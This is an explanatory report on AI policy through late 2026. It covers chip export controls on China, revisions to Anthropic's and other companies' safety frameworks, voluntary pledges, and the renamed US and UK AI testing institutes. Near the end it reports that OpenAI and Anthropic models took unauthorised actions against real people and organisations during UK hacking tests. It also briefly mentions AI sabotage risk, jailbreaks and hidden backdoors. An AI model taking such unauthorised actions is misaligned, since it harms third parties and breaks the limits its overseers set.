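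On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. He said he probably became aware around 2025 that people might be smuggling Nvidia chips into China, but did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting any. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received, and McGuire describes his answers as evasive. Investigators have yet to establish whether Nvidia knew who was behind Megaspeed. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, presented chip smuggling as a rare subject on which both parties agree (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

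The case points to a weakness in compliance that a stricter TPP limit would not fix. BIS relies on sellers to find out who their customers are, and sellers lose money when they turn customers away.

### Did the controls hold China back?

Estimates of China's own capacity suggest that they did. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other evidence that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put this at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

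*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of computing power is about 25 times smaller than Nvidia's, because Huawei makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. Somala and Bye attribute much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up to export controls, since these cover manufacturing equipment as well as finished chips. Another obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips. The United States restricted its export to China in December 2024 (BIS, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, 2024). Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

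With a gap this large, even limited sales can add meaningfully to China's computing power. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter would amount to 80,000 H200s, roughly enough for another Horinger. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. American sellers asked to export more than three million chips.

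Critics of the controls argue that they sped up the growth of China's own chip industry. When Chinese companies cannot rely on buying from Nvidia, they have a strong reason to buy from Huawei, which can use the revenue and feedback to improve its products. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips have already begun to run popular models and are starting to train some. Kessler defended H200 sales partly by arguing that they would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". On this view, the United States keeps more influence if Chinese programmers continue to build software around Nvidia's chips.

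It is hard to say how much of this substitution the controls caused. China had been trying to build its own chip industry for years before 2022, and in 2025 its government discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after Washington allowed sales to resume. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented.

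Both arguments can be right, since the controls can reduce China's computing power today while encouraging investments that increase it later. The production estimates support the case for the controls for at least the next two years. But they compare only the chips each country makes, and Chinese companies also rent computing power. The estimated 1 million rented H100-equivalents are about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. Until November 2026, the controls probably limited what China could build at home much more than what its companies could use.

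### Reversal or oscillation?

The main changes since 2022 are easier to compare side by side:

| Date | Change | Legal form | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips | Interim final rule | Tighter |
| October 2023 | TPP and density limits | Interim final rule | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Interim final rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Letter to the company | Tighter |
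| May 2025 | No enforcement of the Diffusion Rule | Announcement | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales resume | Decisions on licences | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Final rule | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access and five more countries | Interim final rule | Tighter |

Several of these changes were reversals, but the controls as a whole have survived. Exporters have needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, even while officials were granting licences for the H200. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster see a clear long-term expansion of the controls "in fits and starts".

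The US has reversed its rules on particular chips. Nvidia could sell the H20 freely, then could not sell it, then could sell it if the government got a share of the revenue. But the range of things under control has mostly grown, from chips and equipment to memory and rented computing power. The controls have therefore stayed in legal force and kept much of their content, though their goal has become less clear now that the government takes a share of some sales.

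Agency discretion explains why the same controls could tighten or loosen. Officials decide who gets a licence, and they can turn a near-ban into a large trade, or the reverse, by changing how they review applications. They make most of those decisions in private. They can also suspend rules, as in November 2025, when BIS suspended for a year a rule that extended some restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies (BIS, 2025).

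This flexibility lets an administration use the controls in negotiations. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump of turning them into a "bargaining chip". Meeks pointed out that the Commerce Department had gone longer without adding a Chinese company to its blacklist than at any time in more than a decade (The Standard, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, July 2026). BIS also does not always control its own rules. It announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen.

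But discretion also has the advantage that BIS can tighten controls without waiting for Congress. BIS took about a year to respond to the A800 and could stop sales of the H20 with a letter. If the 2022 limits had been in a statute, Nvidia could have gone on selling the A800 and H800 until Congress passed another one.

### Congress tries to limit the discretion

Three bills would take some of these choices away from the executive branch. Representative Brian Mast introduced one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, in December 2025 in response to the H200 decision. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compared its system of congressional review to the one for arms sales. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*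 (2026).

In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The defence bill is a useful place for it because Congress has passed one every year for more than 50 years. China objected that the three measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

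Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the versions that congressional leaders agreed to include in the bill for fiscal year 2027:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also address remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
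- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales to China of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Their governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China into a requirement for American permission.

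Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement the leaders needed, agreed on 3 December. Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December, but McGuire thought it probably would before the end of the year. Congress had dropped a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

If the bill becomes law, a president will no longer be able to approve Blackwell sales with an announcement like the one on the H200. But an 18-month ban that began in January 2027 could end in July 2028, when Blackwell would be more than four years old, and officials might then regain the power to license it. The 30-day review may also be a weak check, because under the procedure for arms sales, Congress can stop a sale only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The executive branch would still decide most cases for the H200 and other chips below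 the Blackwell level.

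## What became of AI companies' safety commitments?

A company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes, whereas BIS needs at least a formal rule or a letter to change a chip control. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the main promise in its framework, which was to stop training and releasing models if its safeguards were not good enough. It kept the safeguards it already had and began to publish more about its risks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors did without them. Companies have also made joint pledges to governments, but these cannot be enforced.

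### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The company wanted to prepare for dangers that did not exist yet, so it promised to put certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL).

ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic would have to make these models' weights harder to steal and add classifiers, AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. If a model reached ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable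 of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, to be filled in as models improved. In an assessment of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped to push its own staff to build safeguards in time and to encourage other companies to do the same. Both happened to some extent. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks.

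### Eight revisions in three years

The early revisions mostly loosened details. Under the first version, Anthropic had to test its models at least every three months. The tests also had to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) below a dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could predict capabilities that precisely. It also admitted to some lapses, listed in its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged the added risk to be minimal.

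In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) before it built models at the level below. In May, the same month it activated ASL-3, the company narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing model weights.

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as Version 3.0 in February 2026 and amended it four times by July. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

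| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Do not train or deploy | Delay in two competitive situations |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at replacing all research staff or doubling the pace of progress |
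| Reports | On capabilities and safeguards | On overall risk, every three to six months |
| Outside review | Expert input | Formal review in certain cases |

Anthropic weakened its promises about future models, but Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it did not lower any existing safeguard. ASL-3 protections remain in place, and the company still promises to maintain them whatever its competitors do.

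In return, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. The company sets these goals and decides whether it has met them. One was to build an internal method as effective at finding jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early.

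The Risk Reports are more demanding. Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its public models and from some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic uses eight numbered claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Outsiders can dispute each claim separately. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has already questioned the report's methodology.

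Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request a review.

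### When would Anthropic delay a model now?

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which involve highly capable models:

1. Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
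2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless. That may well be the most likely case, and the one where the old promise would have set Anthropic back the most.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. To illustrate the second test, Anthropic supposes that compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

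Version 3.4 clarified that only the overall pace matters. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its normal rate without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to normal. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it would expect the trend to continue rather than speed up. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement, but it also means that AI could account for half of all progress without triggering either the promises to delay or the compulsory outside review.

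Anthropic had not promised to pause, but in November 2026 it did. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still did not support a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally, and according to Anthropic's own policy, the risk of sabotage by AI is likely to arise first inside AI companies.

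### Were Anthropic's reasons good ones?

One of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to show that a model is safe, but passing them does not show that a model is dangerous either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the lower threshold for automated research.

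The tests had clearly become obsolete, because they were still in use but no longer separated dangerous models from safe ones. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause was instead a reversal, since a company can stop training even if its tests are imprecise. Uncertain tests made the promise harder to apply, but Anthropic had dealt with that in 2025 by activating ASL-3 as a precaution. The rewrite did not remove the ambiguity. Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated research twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

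Another reason was the political climate. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. That was true of Washington in February 2026 but less true elsewhere, and Anthropic mentions that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require safety frameworks. This reason could also stop applying if the politics change. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a plan to propose new policies on the speed of AI research, but a proposal to governments would not restore the company's own promise.

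Anthropic's third reason was that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organisation. RAND's highest standard, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. That is good evidence about SL5, but Anthropic also turned SL4, the next standard down, into a recommendation for the industry, and the passage it quotes does not show that SL4 is impossible.

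One company can always pause by itself. Anthropic objects that this would do more harm than good, since the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. However, Anthropic acknowledged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that this situation had not yet arisen. It withdrew its promise to pause before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

### Is a candid policy better than a promise nobody expects to keep?

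In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the withdrawn promise to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

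Williams and Freund argue that the old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that an actual pause would have been a believable warning to governments because it required a sacrifice. A Risk Report that describes a danger and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

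Williams and Freund nevertheless came to support the change on balance. If competitors had pressed ahead, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or used an escape clause and released the model anyway. Using the clause would have tempted it to play down the danger. The old policy already discouraged honesty, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They think it is better to be honest about the constraints.

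The escape clause strengthens this argument, because the promise had never been absolute. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the much broader 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. But many people believed the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic did not correct them.

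A promise can also be useful even if the company might eventually break it. Amodei argues that good practices spread because companies compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This may work for classifiers, which are fairly cheap, but not for a long pause, which could make a company lose its place at the frontier. That would explain how Anthropic can believe in leading by example and still refuse to pause alone. The release pause in November suggests that some measures fall between these two, since Anthropic accepted at least part of the disadvantage without waiting for its rivals.

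### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version has two main capability levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could create new routes to such harm, and needs safeguards while it is still in development.

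OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other company.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. In the February 2025 version, the company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them. It set out fewer conditions for relaxing its commitments than OpenAI did.

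By the spring of 2025, all three companies, including Anthropic with its 2024 clause, had reserved some freedom to relax their safeguards if a rival was careless. This is understandable for each company, but together the clauses could lower standards. If one developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, a second may relax its own, which gives the third a better excuse to do the same. OpenAI's conditions would slow this, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

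### Three sets of pledges to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders test their models before release, protect unreleased weights, develop ways to label AI-generated content and report publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. There were no penalties for breaking the commitments, which were meant to last until regulations covered much the same issues.

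The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

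President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

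The accord is not legally binding, and its wording would make it hard to enforce even if it were. Connor Martin used to negotiate national security agreements with companies for the US government, which by law had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. He points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. No one could prove that a company had broken such a promise. He also finds the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can decide how far their own oversight extends.

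Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable and sees the accord as a step towards an industry standard. The best evidence for this is the one thing the companies said they "will" do, which is meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If Anthropic is right that acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, regular meetings could help more than another set of individual promises. Competition law may be an obstacle, though, and Martin says it is unclear whether Trump's signature means officials would allow closer cooperation.

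### Have companies kept their pledges?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

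These scores measure what companies have disclosed, which may be less than what they have done. A company with excellent security would score zero if it told nobody about it, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The study therefore shows only that the public had no way to check whether 11 companies protected their weights.

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to verify. Twelve of the 20 signatories had published one by late 2025, some after the deadline. xAI, for example, published a draft in February 2025 and said it would finish the final version within three months, but it took six.

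*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded those twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would still have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its Seoul commitments. But the most important Seoul promise is very hard to check if a framework does not specify when the company would stop.

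Anthropic rewrote its policy after both studies, and the new version is difficult to reconcile with that promise. The company may now go ahead with a model even when it judges the industry's overall risk to be high, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to the danger. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, but no government or other signatory has to agree.

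## What changed when the AI safety institutes were renamed?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether they have kept their safety promises. Britain and the United States created AI safety institutes in 2023 partly to have someone outside the companies test the models. Both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025, but the testing continued. The American institute changed more in 2026, when officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports and President Trump gave other agencies the lead on testing the most advanced models. The British institute has kept testing and publishing.

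### Two institutes without a statute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the British institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit he hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He later told an interviewer that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework," according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The US Commerce Department created its institute at President Biden's direction, also in November 2023 (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and is not a regulator.

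Neither institute has a founding statute or the power to demand access to a model or block its release. Both rely on voluntary agreements with developers. In 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies.

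The institutes have one of the weakest legal forms, because a minister or a commerce secretary can change an institute's name and tasks with an announcement.

### The new names

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The government said AISI would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, crime and the use of AI to help make chemical or biological weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech.

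In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement of a smaller change to the American institute, which would have kept "safety" in its name and left its responsibilities largely the same. In June it instead became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," said the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. But the institute's guidance had always been voluntary, so it had placed few limits on them. A notice from NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main point of contact in the government.

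By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had by then adopted "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, although some experts find it more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

| Subject | US AI Safety Institute, late 2024 | CAISSI, November 2026 |
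|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Guidance and tests for safety | Tests for security risks, voluntary standards, support for American industry |
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision | Commerce Department decision |
| Budget | Up to $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Leadership | Permanent director | Acting director who also runs NIST |
| Testing agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
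| Publication | Guidance and tests of American models | Guidance, and tests of Chinese models up to July |

The mandate has changed more than the first renaming suggested. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre will focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre will also look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help secure American dominance of international standards. Those last two tasks are in tension with testing American models for dangers, since a damaging result could give foreign regulators a reason to act.

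The British institute is larger than the American centre and much better funded, with £360 million (about $480 million) in government money. The American centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British annual budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. This implies that the British institute spends around $80 million a year, so its £360 million would last about six years. The American centre has also lost staff.

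### The international network

The United States announced an International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November. The ten founding members included Japan, Canada and the European Union. The network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It still produces technical work. One publication under the new name, listed by NIST, sets out good practices and open questions for testing AI.

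Unlike the International Atomic Energy Agency, the network has no treaty behind it and no inspectors. Individual institutes also work together directly. The UK AI Security Institute announced closer cooperation with Australia's AI Safety Institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. In July the British and American bodies jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They had also run joint tests before either was renamed, so their working relationship survived the renamings.

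### More tests, fewer public results

In the spring of 2026 CAISI seemed to be gaining influence. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the models themselves could do. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

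Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the agreements a sharp change from the administration's earlier emphasis on innovation without guardrails. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that the company signed an agreement with the British institute at the same time, and that this agreement also covers tests of safeguards.

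CAISI's leadership was much less stable. In April the administration pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

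In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model tests while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results within the government. Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter, which his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

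CAISI still published an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, during the pause, on 17 July. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at the time of its release. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also reports that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed later that month.

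These reports covered Chinese models, as did the DeepSeek evaluations that CAISI published before the pause. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but NIST has listed no comparable full report on an American model since the first renaming. The public may therefore have lost access to the most important results well before June 2026.

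Under its newest name, the centre has published guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. According to NIST, it is also seeking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much AI helps people to do a task. The Associated Press's report in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad. Outsiders can still learn how the centre thinks developers should test models, but not what its own tests of the leading American models have found.

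Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but changes would be hard to detect without published reports.

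### Executive Order 14409 and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than a year and a half after revoking Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a new system for the most advanced models. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes it in three steps:

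1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. They set a threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
3. Developers and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before a wider release.

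The order has some advantages. Its trigger is based on capability, so better algorithms do not make it obsolete, and the NSA has expertise and secret information that CAISI lacks. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is covered only if it is also good at hacking. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also provides no new money.

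The order does not mention CAISI. The agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, but they do not have to use CAISI's tests or staff. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot see what the threshold is or whether it has changed.

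The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would take time, but the centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for funding.

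Other decisions also bypassed CAISI. In June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the directive at the end of the month, once Lutnick was satisfied with the company's safety plan. *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, a Chinese news report by 张, notes that CAISI had no central role, even though it belongs to the same department. CAISI was also not among the agencies named in "Gold Eagle", a programme launched in July to coordinate information about software vulnerabilities.

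Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, days after the companies signed his Accord on Super Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. When the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House did not answer its specific questions but said Trump had formally established the force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. The force could get test results to the president faster. It also adds another body close to the White House to a field where the centre was once the government's main tester, and it does not restore the centre's public reports.

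### Britain kept publishing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so this work began under the old name and continued under the new one. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had held back because of its hacking ability. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* argues that other governments need such work because they do not want to depend on companies' claims or classified American assessments.

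AISI has also disclosed problems with its own tests. In August it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during hacking tests. It then changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also published some of its evaluation software so that other researchers can use it.

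The institute's scope has narrowed, but it covers more than weapons and hacking. In the same month, for example, it published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask.

### Did only the name change?

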